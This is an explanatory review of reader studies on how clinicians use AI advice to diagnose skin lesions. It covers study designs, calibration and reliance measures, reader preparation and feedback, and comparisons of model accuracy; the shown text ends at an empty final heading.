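# Practice trials, feedback and confidence ratings in studies of clinicians using AI to diagnose skin disease

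## How does a study of clinicians reading skin images with AI work?

Dermatologists diagnose skin disease largely by looking at it. When a spot might be cancer, they examine it with the naked eye and then often through a dermoscope, a lit magnifier. They then decide whether to leave it alone, monitor it or take a biopsy for a pathologist to examine. AI models can now do part of this visual examination. A model can analyze a photograph and return a diagnosis or a probability of cancer within seconds, and the clinician can use or ignore this output.

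Researchers use reader studies to test what clinicians do with such software. In a reader study, a group of people (the readers) diagnose a fixed set of cases with and without advice from the model. Advice means anything the model shows the reader, such as a diagnosis, a probability, a set of similar images or an explanation. Before the scored cases, readers may get a tutorial (instructions and examples) or practice trials (unscored cases). During the task they may get feedback, and in many studies they also rate their confidence. Few dermatology studies have used randomisation to test whether any of this preparation makes readers better at judging their own answers or the model's.

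### One reader, one case

Suppose a dermatologist opens case 14 of 40 in a web browser and sees a dermoscopic image of a brown, slightly lopsided lesion from a man's back. She picks "naevus", an ordinary mole, from a list of diagnoses, sets her confidence to 70% on a slider, and ticks "no referral". The AI's advice appears only after she has answered, and it gives melanoma a probability of 81%. She looks again, notices a grey patch she had missed, changes her answer to melanoma at 60% confidence and asks for a biopsy. The next image loads, and nobody tells her what the lesion was. The researchers know because a pathologist examined the tissue.

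The case is invented, but each step has a counterpart in real experiments. Vodrahalli and colleagues, whose 2022 data *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reuses, asked 37 dermatologists whether a lesion in a single image needed a biopsy. The dermatologists answered on a slider that ran from benign to malignant, saw advice from a model that was right 83% of the time, and answered again. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists for three answers about each of 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs: how likely it was, from 0 to 100%, whether it was present or absent, and whether they would want a colleague's opinion. Estimating how likely a finding is differs from deciding what to do about it. A dermatologist may think melanoma only 20% likely and still order the biopsy, because a missed melanoma would harm the patient far more than a small scar.

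### The main designs

*Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reviewed twelve studies. In nine of them, the same reader diagnosed each case first without AI and then with it. This design lets researchers count individual changes of mind. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used it with 46 physicians and written dermatology questions instead of images. The physicians answered alone, read a language model's answer with its cited sources, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 decisions, 498 stayed right, 105 stayed wrong, 110 went from wrong to right, and 23 went from right to wrong.

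The design doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the advice, because the aided answer is also a second look, and a reader with another chance will catch some slips without any help. The same problem affects the eye-tracking experiment of Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 dermoscopic images with only an AI prediction, then the same images with a prediction and an explanation. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on melanomas and the accuracy on moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The explanations always came in the later phase, so repeat viewing may account for part of the 2.8-point gain. No phase ran without AI, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the prediction alone contributed.

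Asking for an unaided answer first also changes how readers use the AI's advice. Fogliato and colleagues showed the AI's output to some radiologists from the start and to others only after they had committed to an answer. Those who saw it from the start marked 71% of the AI's flagged findings as present, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The group that answered first revised only 70 of its 10,560 judgments. These figures are rough, since one group had 11 readers and the other had 8, but they suggest that a study requiring an unaided answer first may understate how much the advice would influence clinicians who see it from the start in a clinic.

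In a crossover study, readers go through the same cases in two sessions, with AI for a given case in only one of them. Instead of taking a second look immediately, they wait between sessions so that their memory of the cases can fade. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, each reader interpreted half the scans with AI and half without, then swapped after a month. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), US guidance for software that marks suspicious areas on radiology images, recommends a gap of at least four weeks. However, Nuutinen and Leskelä (2023), in *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians*, found gaps from a few hours to two months among 29 studies, none of them on skin. The crossover design makes it harder to tell why an individual decision changed. A radiologist who reads the same scan differently in March and April may have followed the AI's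 advice or may be inconsistent.

Researchers can also use different cases for the aided and unaided parts. In one of the studies that Krakowski and colleagues reviewed, Lucius and colleagues gave 19 primary care physicians 35 dermoscopic images without AI and then 35 new ones with it, at 45 seconds an image. Memory cannot affect the result, but a slightly easier second set would look like a benefit of AI. Jain and colleagues dealt with this by dividing 40 primary care physicians and nurse practitioners into two groups that read the same 1,048 cases, with each case aided for one group and unaided for the other, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. Neither design can show a reader changing their mind, because no reader answers the same case twice.

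The remaining design uses separate groups. Vodrahalli and colleagues randomly told some dermatologists that their advice came from an AI and others that it came from peers, which would probably not work twice on the same person. Han and colleagues divided patients instead of readers. The 576 patients, all with suspected skin cancer, had either an ordinary examination or one in which the doctor also consulted an AI. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reports that non-expert physicians in this trial were 53.9% accurate with AI and 43.8% accurate without it. Random groups support the clearest causal claims, but they need many participants, because readers differ so much in skill that a small group can be better or worse by chance. Studies of training still rely on this design because someone who has taken a tutorial cannot afterwards serve as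 an untrained reader.

### What the answers measure

Calibration is the match between how sure readers say they are and how often they are right. If the dermatologist in the invented case reports 70% confidence on each of ten lesions, she is well calibrated at that level if she gets seven right and overconfident if she gets five right. Formulas can combine the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the whole confidence scale.

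Discrimination is how well a reader's answers or probabilities separate one condition from another. A reader can have good discrimination but poor calibration, or the reverse. For example, a reader who gives every melanoma a 40% chance of being melanoma and every mole a 20% chance separates the two perfectly, but is poorly calibrated because the correct figures are 100% and 0%. A reader who gives every lesion a 30% chance, in a set where 30% are melanomas, is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

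Reliance is what a reader does with advice, which researchers observe in whether the reader keeps or changes an answer. The dermatologist relied on the model when she changed her diagnosis from naevus to melanoma. If she had answered melanoma from the start, the same advice would not have changed her diagnosis, and the researchers could not have told whether it influenced her. They therefore look mostly at cases where the reader's first answer differs from the model's.

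Appropriate reliance means taking advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The switch in case 14 was appropriate if the lesion was a melanoma, but not if it was a harmless mole, even if switching seemed sensible at the time. Researchers score taking right advice as relative AI reliance (RAIR) and rejecting wrong advice as relative self-reliance (RSR). They keep the two scores separate because a reader who copies every output will take all of the good advice and all of the bad. Such copying reflects automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough scrutiny.

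### How often the advice is wrong

Krakowski and colleagues pooled ten studies and found that AI advice helped clinicians on average. Sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) rose from 74.8% without AI to 81.1% with it, and specificity (the share of harmless lesions they recognised as harmless) rose from 81.5% to 86.1%. Two of the studies in the review also reported that clinicians did worse when the AI's recommendation was incorrect. Models still make enough mistakes for this to matter, so a tutorial can't simply tell readers to follow the AI's advice.

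In 2026, Anriot and colleagues, in *JAMA Dermatology*, compared AI models with 652 physicians on 1,117 cases, each with a history, a clinical photograph and a dermoscopic image. They deliberately included rare and difficult lesions and photographs of uneven quality. LaGrego (2026), in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, reports that the physicians chose the correct diagnostic category out of nine 65.9% of the time. Accuracy was 59.1% for those with less than a year of dermoscopy experience and 74.2% for those with more than ten years. The best model, a version of PanDerm that used only the dermoscopic images, scored 72.2%. PanDerm is a foundation model, which means that its developers trained it on a broad range of images before adapting it to particular tasks. A version that also used the clinical photographs and patient details scored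 66.3%, and an older neural network scored 56.7%.

PanDerm did better at the simpler task of sorting benign from malignant, with a specificity of 94% against the physicians' 65%, although the experts still had the highest sensitivity. The study compared models with physicians and did not measure how physicians use a model's advice, but its figures give some idea of what good reliance would look like. A beginner who copied PanDerm on every case would improve from about 59% to 72%, while an expert who did so would lose two points, and both would be wrong on more than a quarter of the cases.

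Lynch (2026), a practising dermatologist, ran the other test, reported in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*. Lynch gave images of 200 lesions to three models. Two were GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which were among the most capable general-purpose language models available that October. The third was Inception v3, a 2015 convolutional neural network (CNN, a type of image-recognition program) that Lynch had fine-tuned on 68,011 skin images. All three chose among the same six diagnoses. The counts below show the number of lesions for which each model's first choice was correct.

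| True diagnosis | Lesions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 25 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 25 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis (precancerous) | 20 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Naevus | 50 | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis (harmless) | 50 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All | 200 | 84 (42%) | 85 (42%) | 125 (62%) |

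These lesions were harder to diagnose than those a clinic usually sees, because every one, including the harmless ones, had worried a clinician enough to take a biopsy. The network also had some advantage, because its training images came from the archive of the same international collaboration that released the test set, though Lynch removed the test patients' images first. So neither 42% nor 62% is an estimate of accuracy in everyday practice. The specialised network misdiagnosed 17 of 30 melanomas, and both language models mistook one melanoma on an ear for a seborrhoeic keratosis, which a patient can safely go home with.

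### Three things a reader can misjudge

A clinician using such a model has to judge how good they are at diagnosis, how good the model is in general, and whether the model is right about the lesion on the screen. They can get any one of these wrong and still get the other two right.

A physician in their first year of dermoscopy may expect to be right on 80% of cases like those in Anriot and colleagues' study, where peers average 59%. Even if this physician knows the model's accuracy exactly, they will stick with too many wrong answers when the model disagrees. Another reader may have a fair idea of their own limits but overestimate the model. From what they have heard about AI, they may assume that GPT-6 Astra names nine in ten lesions correctly, when it named about four in ten on Lynch's set.

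However, knowing the overall figure is not enough to judge whether a single diagnosis is right. GPT-6 Astra recognised all 25 basal cell carcinomas, but Lynch found that it gave that diagnosis to 75 lesions, including 14 melanomas, so the diagnosis was right only one time in three. The model's stated confidence is not a reliable guide to when to doubt it either, since it diagnosed one melanoma as basal cell carcinoma with 95% confidence. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) found the same weakness in other general-purpose models over 318 cases. Their average confidence in their leading diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5, and it barely changed with the difficulty of the case: its correlation with dermatologists' own confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.

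### Where training can enter

In the tutorial, the earliest stage, researchers can explain the confidence scale, as the lung screening team did with a guide to its 0 to 100 score, or state how accurate the model is. They can also check that readers have understood. Fogliato and colleagues required readers to answer ten questions correctly before starting. Tutorials can include worked examples too, and the choice of examples can bias readers toward or against relying on the AI before the first scored case. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans, readers began with five sample cases that the AI got right, which the researchers chose partly to build trust in the tool.

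Readers then do practice trials, with or without being shown the correct answers. The radiologists in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* practised on ten chest X-rays and got no feedback. Once scoring starts, researchers can reveal the correct diagnosis after each case (outcome feedback), which lets readers check both their own answer and the model's. After a block of cases, researchers can also tell readers how accurate or well calibrated they have been (performance feedback), which most directly informs readers' views of their own skill. In a crossover study, researchers can fit a whole training course into the weeks between sessions.

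The physicians in Lucius and colleagues' study got some unplanned practice, because they diagnosed 35 images under time pressure before seeing any advice.

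## What are readers told and shown before the scored cases begin?

Planned preparation is usually brief. In the dermatology studies that describe it, readers get written instructions on how the survey works and sometimes a guide to the model's output, but they seldom get a practice case. Researchers differ in whether they tell readers how accurate the model is and how many of the lesions are cancers. Both facts can change how a sensible reader responds to the model's advice.

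### How individual studies prepared their readers

Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, told their readers more than most studies do. Twelve dermatologists at German university hospitals each classified 100 dermoscopic images as melanomas or naevi, first alone and then with a neural network's diagnosis. They learned by email how the surveys worked and that half the lesions were melanomas and half naevi. For the aided part, they were also told that the network had a sensitivity of 78%, a specificity of 81% and an accuracy of 80% on separate images, averaged over the 24 versions used in the study. The aided images were split into two surveys of 50, and the dermatologists got their results for the first as soon as they finished it. All 12 were also co-authors of the paper, so they were not typical recruits.

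*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the PanDerm model, tested readers on DermaChallenge, a website where the Medical University of Vienna teaches dermoscopy. The 41 participants were active users of the site, so they already knew how to use it. All of them still had to finish three introductory levels, which familiarised them with the interface and the types of image. They then worked through batches of ten lesions, choosing one of seven diagnoses and answering again after seeing PanDerm's probability for each diagnosis.

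Before taking part, the 36 US dermatologists in *Clinical Utility of a Digital Dermoscopy Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Device* (Witkowski, Burshtein and colleagues, 2024) received instructions on interpreting a smartphone-based device that gives one of three results. "Suspicious" calls for further evaluation, such as a biopsy or a colleague's opinion. "Unremarkable" means low concern and another check within six months. "Error" means that the device cannot assess the image, and after three errors in a row the dermatologist should disregard it. The researchers did not tell participants how many of the 50 lesions were malignant, and the article mentions no practice cases.

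Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested 116 clinicians in three phases: alone, with an AI diagnosis, and with an AI diagnosis plus an explanation. The study's *Reporting summary*, a standard form that accompanies the paper, covers recruitment, rating scales and exclusion rules but mentions no tutorial, practice case or feedback. In their later eye-tracking experiment, Chanda and colleagues gave instructions mostly about the equipment. Participants using a webcam had to keep a light in front of them and their head still. Participants were not told the mix of lesions or that the second phase would repeat the images from the first.

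In their 2026 study of written dermatology questions, Chanda and colleagues gave physicians the unusual task of judging whether each source cited by the language model, CORA, supported its answer. They told the physicians to judge this separately from whether the answer was correct, and repeated the instruction above every rating. The invitations did not disclose that some of CORA's answers were wrong, and the physicians never found out which ones.

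The table compares the six studies. "Not reported" means that the published description does not mention an item, though it may still have been part of the study.

| Study | Readers | Instructions | Stated model accuracy | Practice cases | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maron and colleagues | 12 dermatologists | Email on the surveys and the mix of lesions | 80% (sensitivity 78%, specificity 81%) | Not reported | Own results after the first 50 aided images |
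| Yan and colleagues, skin cancer study | 41 DermaChallenge users | Not reported, apart from the levels | Not reported | Three introductory levels | Not reported |
| Witkowski and colleagues | 36 dermatologists | How to interpret the device's output | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | 116 clinicians | None in the reporting summary | None in the reporting summary | None in the reporting summary | None in the reporting summary |
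| Chanda and colleagues, eye tracking | 76 dermatologists | Study set-up and eye tracker | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Chanda and colleagues, CORA | 46 physicians | How to rate citations, repeated each time | Not reported; invitations silent about errors | Not reported | None |

Readers may be able to work out the mix of lesions even when researchers keep it secret. Every batch in the PanDerm skin cancer study contained two melanomas, three naevi and one lesion from each of the five other categories. Readers completed an average of about four batches each, so an attentive reader could have noticed the pattern and used it to decide a doubtful case. Yan and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in another experiment, where 12 clinicians looked for melanoma in series of images taken over time. They included ten melanomas with only one image each so that clinicians would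 not assume the first image in a series was always benign.

### What preparation can teach

A reader new to a study may have to learn the interface, the rating scale, the disease and the model.

Readers have to learn where things are in the interface and what they do. According to Krakowski and colleagues, the model in Jain and colleagues' study displayed up to five diagnoses, a confidence level from 0 to 5 and a set of similar images. A nurse practitioner seeing this for the first time could easily mistake the similar images for confirmed examples of the leading diagnosis. Getting used to the screen should help with both unaided and aided answers, mostly over the first few cases.

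Confidence scales need explaining because their numbers have no fixed meaning. Maron and colleagues asked for confidence from 0 to 10, Witkowski and colleagues from 0 to 3, and the 2024 explanation study from 1 to 10. Two dermatologists who feel equally sure of a melanoma may enter 6 and 8. Practice with the scale could bring their ratings closer together without changing their diagnoses. The 2024 team instead relied on a check afterwards. Its *Reporting summary* gives a rule to exclude anyone who gave the same rating to all 15 images, and nobody did. This check can identify a reader who ignores the scale but not one who interprets it differently from other readers.

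Practice cases can also teach dermatology, especially if readers see the correct diagnosis afterwards. A beginner who has just seen several basal cell carcinomas with their diagnoses will probably recognise the next one more easily, with or without AI. Knowledge of the model, such as which conditions it confuses and what its confidence scores mean, should affect only the answers that readers give with its advice.

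A single practice phase can teach readers about both the model's errors and dermoscopy itself. Suppose researchers give beginners 20 practice lesions with AI advice and reveal the pathologist's diagnosis after each. Suppose these beginners then reject more of the model's wrong diagnoses in the scored cases than an untrained group does. They may have learned that the model overdiagnoses basal cell carcinoma, or they may have learned more dermoscopy, in which case they would reject the same wrong diagnosis from a colleague. Testing their unaided accuracy before and after the practice would help distinguish these explanations.

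Yan and colleagues also used the DermaChallenge levels to measure experience. They compared each person's score on the first attempt with the average for all users of the site, and classed 11 readers as low, 21 as medium and 9 as high. PanDerm's help then raised accuracy by 17 percentage points in the low group and 6 in the high group. The pattern is plausible, since Krakowski and colleagues likewise found the largest gains among clinicians outside dermatology. But a capable clinician who scored poorly because the image types were unfamiliar would have been placed in too low a group. Any dermoscopy that the levels taught would also have made the "low" readers slightly more experienced by the time the scored cases began.

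### Practice that nobody planned

In three of these six studies, as in Lucius and colleagues' study, readers diagnosed a block of cases before they saw any advice. Witkowski and colleagues had each dermatologist assess all 50 lesions from ordinary photographs, then all 50 again with dermoscopic images, and showed the device's output only in the third round. The researchers needed the earlier rounds to measure performance without AI, but those 100 assessments also gave the dermatologists a good deal of practice with the questionnaire and those particular lesions.

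The first phase of the 2024 explanation study may have taught clinicians the terms the AI would later use. They had to pick the features that supported their diagnosis from a fixed list and mark them on the image. In the third phase, the AI explained its diagnoses with features from the same list. By then the participants had practised using the list on 15 images, which a dermatologist using the tool for the first time in a clinic would not have done. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that people familiar with such a descriptive system benefit more from explanations that use it.

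Maron and colleagues checked for a learning effect, which is unusual. They found no detectable change between the first and second surveys of unaided images, so 50 cases without feedback did not measurably improve the dermatologists' diagnoses. But in the aided surveys, the dermatologists switched to the network's answer in 38% of disagreements the first time and 49% the second time, after they had seen their results.

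The extra switching was mostly in the right direction. When the dermatologists had been wrong and the network right, they switched in 52% of cases, up from 39%. The paper's approximate counts imply that they gave up about two in five of their correct answers when the network was wrong, in both surveys. If they learned anything, they learned to accept more of the network's good advice, but they got no better at spotting its mistakes. Even this is uncertain, because there were only 12 dermatologists and the changes in sensitivity and specificity between the two aided surveys were not statistically significant. They had also seen 50 aided cases before the second survey, so the change could have come from experience with the network as easily as from the feedback.

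Planned practice is scarce partly because it takes up readers' time and attention. When Chanda and colleagues piloted their eye-tracking experiment, they heard that more than 20 images tired participants, so they used 16. Five practice cases would have brought the total to 21. Witkowski and colleagues' participants each had to answer 798 questions, and few busy clinicians would want a tutorial as well.

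### Should researchers state the model's accuracy?

Telling readers the model's accuracy beforehand gives them all the same starting point. Otherwise, one dermatologist may expect the model to be nearly perfect, while another may expect a gimmick. Sharing the accuracy is also realistic, since a clinic considering a diagnostic tool would want to see its test results first.

The dermatologists in Maron and colleagues' study knew that the network had been 80% accurate, but they did not simply copy it. When they disagreed with the network, they switched to its answer 43% of the time, although it was right in about seven out of ten of these cases. Working alone, they were right on only 65% of the images, and they may have been reluctant to switch because they knew the network's accuracy but not yet their own. Since every dermatologist received the network's figures, the results can't show whether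 the figures made anyone more or less willing to switch.

A more serious objection is that accuracy on one set of lesions may not carry over to another. The device in Witkowski and colleagues' study had earlier achieved a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 83.3%, but on the 50 lesions in their experiment it achieved 100% and 68%. A dermatologist relying on the earlier results would have trusted "unremarkable" results too little, since the device missed no cancers in the experiment, and would have expected about four false alarms among the 25 benign lesions instead of eight.

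Even accuracy figures that hold for new cases can mislead readers if the mix of lesions changes. Maron and colleagues told their readers that the network had a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 81%. Among 50 melanomas and 50 naevi, a network with these figures flags 39 melanomas and nine or ten naevi, so about 80% of its melanoma diagnoses are right. Among 50 melanomas and 950 naevi, it still flags 39 melanomas but also about 180 naevi, so only 18% of its melanoma diagnoses are right. A reader who learns from balanced practice cases to expect four out of five melanoma warnings to be right would badly overrate them in a clinic where melanoma is uncommon. Maron and colleagues avoided part of this problem by also telling readers the mix of lesions.

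Researchers may also have a scientific reason not to warn physicians about a model's errors. If they want to know how far physicians trust the model by default, a warning would change the behaviour they are studying. CORA's underlying language model was wrong on about one in seven of the questions eligible for the 2026 study, and physicians had to find out for themselves that it made mistakes. A responsible hospital, however, would surely tell its staff that such a system can be wrong, and physicians who had been warned might resist bad advice better than those in the experiment did.

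Confidence scores for individual cases help more than an overall figure, provided that readers understand them. In Maron and colleagues' study, the network's average confidence was 72% when it was right and 35% when it was wrong, so a low score was a good reason to look again. But the scale needed some explanation, because a dermatologist could easily have taken a score near 0% to mean that the network was almost certainly wrong. It actually meant something close to a toss-up. With only two diagnoses to choose from, the favoured one would normally have a probability of at least 50%, and the researchers had stretched that range to run from 0% to 100%.

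In their 2024 study, Chanda and colleagues calibrated the network's confidence scores to match how often it was right. They used temperature scaling, which adjusts the network's raw scores by a constant factor. Readers need a sentence explaining this to benefit from it, because they can't tell from a score of 70% whether it has been calibrated.

On balance, researchers who want to know how well clinicians can use a tool should tell them its accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, and what kind of cases those figures came from. Withholding the figures is defensible in a study of clinicians' default trust. In both cases, the published paper needs to report what the clinicians knew, because the same rate of switching means something different if they had been told to expect one error in every five cases.

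### How often do papers describe the preparation?

In their review of 12 studies, Krakowski and colleagues did not collect information on what readers were told and shown before the scored cases began. They recorded each study's algorithm, participants, patients, target condition, reference standard, setting and design, and funding. Their summary table mentions what participants knew about the model's performance only in the entry for Maron and colleagues. More of the 12 papers may describe this, because a short table entry can leave out details from the original paper.

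The review's quality assessment did not cover readers' preparation either. It used QUADAS-2, a standard tool for judging studies of diagnostic tests, which covers the choice of patients, the test, the reference standard, and the flow and timing of the study. The tool suits studies of blood tests or scans better than studies whose results depend on how a person responds to a machine. Krakowski and colleagues recognise that a clinician's view of the AI's performance may influence whether they take its advice, and they recommend future research on personality, cognitive style and cognitive biases. Their call for fuller reporting concerns the images that developers use to train and test models.

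Clinicians' sensitivity varied more across the review's studies with AI than without it. Differences between the models probably explain much of that variation. It may also have contributed that some readers knew the model's accuracy and others may not have, but the review did not collect the data needed to estimate how much.

### What guidelines and regulators ask for

Two reporting guidelines deal with the people who use medical AI. Under DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for early tests of AI decision support in live clinical settings, authors should describe how they familiarised users with the system, including any training before the study. They should also report how users' performance changed with experience, if they evaluated this. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 guideline for randomised trials, is narrower on this subject. Authors should state whether people handled the AI's input data and what expertise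 this required, as when a doctor has to choose which image to submit.

Most dermatology reader studies fall outside both guidelines because they use stored images and do not randomise their readers. Chanda and colleagues still followed CONSORT-AI in reporting how participants moved through the CORA study. Their paper is also one of the few to state explicitly that readers received no feedback. The 2024 explanation study followed STARD, a guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies.

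US regulators have required training for at least one skin-lesion device. In 2011 the FDA approved MelaFind, a scanner that analysed suspicious moles under several wavelengths of light, for use only by dermatologists who had completed a training programme. The device needed careful use. Witkowski and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 98.4% for melanoma but a specificity of 9.9%, so it flagged about nine in ten harmless lesions. It left clinical use in 2017.

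The FDA also limits some devices to particular professions. It has cleared DermaSensor, a handheld device that shines light into the skin, for primary care physicians deciding whether to refer patients over 40 to a dermatologist. Witkowski and colleagues tested a smartphone-based device that has the FDA's "breakthrough" designation, which can speed up a review but is not an approval. They list the "limited training required" among the device's advantages, but all 36 dermatologists in their study had the same instructions, so the experiment could not show how much training is enough.

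## What do readers do with right and wrong advice, and how is it measured?

Preparation is worthwhile only if it changes what readers do when the model disagrees with them, and average accuracy is a poor measure of this. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to place 24 lesions on a slider from benign to malignant. The dermatologists answered alone, then saw advice that the researchers had made wrong for five lesions, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%. Of the 5,352 answers, 142 changed from wrong to right and 88 from right to wrong. Average accuracy would have risen by the same amount if 54 answers had changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong.

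The average also depends on how often the model is wrong. These dermatologists gained about 3 points on lesions with right advice and lost about 7 on lesions with wrong advice. At those rates, the overall gain would disappear if the model were wrong on three lesions in ten instead of five in 24. The model could well be wrong that often in a clinic whose patients differ from those in its training images.

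### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that avoid both problems, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). RAIR is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right AI advice in which the reader switched to the AI's answer. RSR is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong AI advice in which the reader kept the first answer.

The 2026 CORA study of written dermatology questions illustrates the calculation. Chanda and colleagues report enough figures to sort all 736 decisions by whether the physician's first answer was right and whether CORA's answer was right.

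| Physician's first answer | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 473 decisions: 467 stayed right, 6 became wrong | 48 decisions: 31 stayed right, 17 became wrong |
| Wrong | 171 decisions: 110 became right, 61 stayed wrong | 44 decisions: all stayed wrong |

Physicians switched to CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 decisions where they had been wrong and CORA was right, so RAIR was 64.3%. They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 decisions where they had been right and CORA was wrong, so RSR was 64.6%. Neither score includes the six decisions in which a physician gave up a right answer even though CORA had given the same one.

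The physicians were right in 82.6% of decisions. They would have been right in 87.5% if they had copied CORA every time, and in about 93% if they had scored perfectly on both RAIR and RSR and made no other changes of mind.

The 46 physicians had only 48 chances to resist wrong advice, about one each, so the study can estimate RSR for the group but can't identify which physicians were good at catching CORA's mistakes. Even the group estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 51% to 78%.

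Older measures are simpler but harder to interpret. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two: the agreement fraction, which is the share of all final answers that match the AI's, and the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the reader changes to the AI's answer. A high agreement fraction may mean only that the reader and the AI are both good at the task. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, raises a similar objection to counting how often readers "follow" correct advice. In the CORA study, CORA was right in 644 decisions, but in 473 of them the physicians had chosen the right answer before seeing its advice, so counting those as successful reliance would be misleading.

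The switch fraction avoids this problem, but it doesn't separate good switches from bad ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, found that RAIR and RSR are now common but consensus on which measures to use is still limited.

RAIR and RSR can also mislead in studies of training, because a course that improves unaided diagnosis changes which cases count towards the scores. If a beginner learns to recognise obvious basal cell carcinomas, they no longer get those cases wrong, so the cases drop out of RAIR. The lesions that remain are harder, and correct advice about them may be less convincing. RAIR could then fall even though the beginner uses advice just as well as before.

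### When a citation seems to support the answer

Physicians used CORA's advice very differently depending on whether they thought the cited sources supported it.

| Score | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| RSR | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA gave wrong advice that a source appeared to support, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians did not reliably notice when a passage was about the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence needed to answer the question.

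It was still reasonable for the physicians to pay attention to the citations. In disagreements where one side was right, CORA was right 84% of the time if the physician judged a citation supportive and 67% of the time if not. By accepting supported answers, the physicians corrected 93 errors and made 15 new ones. When they judged an answer unsupported, they kept 23 right answers, for an RSR of 92%, but also rejected 33 corrections. On these 75 unsupported answers, copying CORA every time would have produced a net gain of 25 right answers, compared with 15 from the physicians' own choices. Whether they rejected too many corrections depends on how much each error would harm a patient, which neither score takes into account.

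The split is also very uncertain. The RSR of 34.8% is based on 23 decisions, and its confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%. More importantly, the researchers did not randomise citation support. The physicians rated it themselves after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously, in which case the citations did not cause the switch. Misleading citations may also have been more common on difficult questions, where physicians were less sure.

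To settle this, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment in which right and wrong answers come with sources that support them, sources that merely match the topic, sources that contradict them, or no sources. Their study had no version of CORA without citations. It also hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks. Physicians would normally see these names, which might make them trust a passage more.

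### Whether readers move, and how far

RAIR and RSR register a change only if it turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. A slider can also capture smaller changes, which researchers often express as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A dermatologist who moves from 30 to 50 after seeing advice of 80 has covered 20 of the 50 points between the first answer and the advice, so the weight is 0.4. A weight of 0 means the reader ignored the advice, and 1 means the reader adopted it completely. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, the average weight was only about 0.1. It was slightly higher for right than for wrong advice.

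If readers move an average of 0.1 of the way toward the advice, it could mean that every reader moves a tenth of the way, or that one in ten adopts the advice and the rest ignore it. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, proposed that people respond to advice in two stages. They first decide whether to use the advice at all (activation), and then how far to move toward it (integration).

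They developed this account from experiments with more than 1,100 crowdworkers, who did tasks such as dating paintings and spotting sarcasm in online posts. Everyone doing the same task received advice from the same source, but the researchers told some people it came from an AI and others it came from humans. With paintings, where people expected AI to do better, the AI label raised the share who changed their answer, from 46% to 52%. With sarcasm, where they expected humans to do better, it lowered the share from 40% to 34%. Among those who changed their answer, the label had no detectable effect on how they used the advice.

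The researchers then repeated the experiment with 37 dermatologists making biopsy decisions. Accuracy rose from 67.6% to 74.0% with advice labelled as coming from an AI, and from 67.9% to 74.2% with advice labelled as coming from other people. The dermatologists moved their answers about 30% of the time in both groups. More experienced dermatologists were less likely to move their answers at all, but experience had no clear effect on how far they moved them. Those who were surer of their first answer moved it less often and less far.

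These results come from a small neural network and a small group of dermatologists, so they are weak evidence of how dermatologists would respond to a 2026 model. The two stages are still useful for thinking about training. A tutorial that warns readers about a model's errors might make them ignore the model more often, which would reduce activation for both good and bad advice. Teaching them to treat a probability of 60% differently from one of 95% would be more likely to affect how far they move.

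### Who changes their answer?

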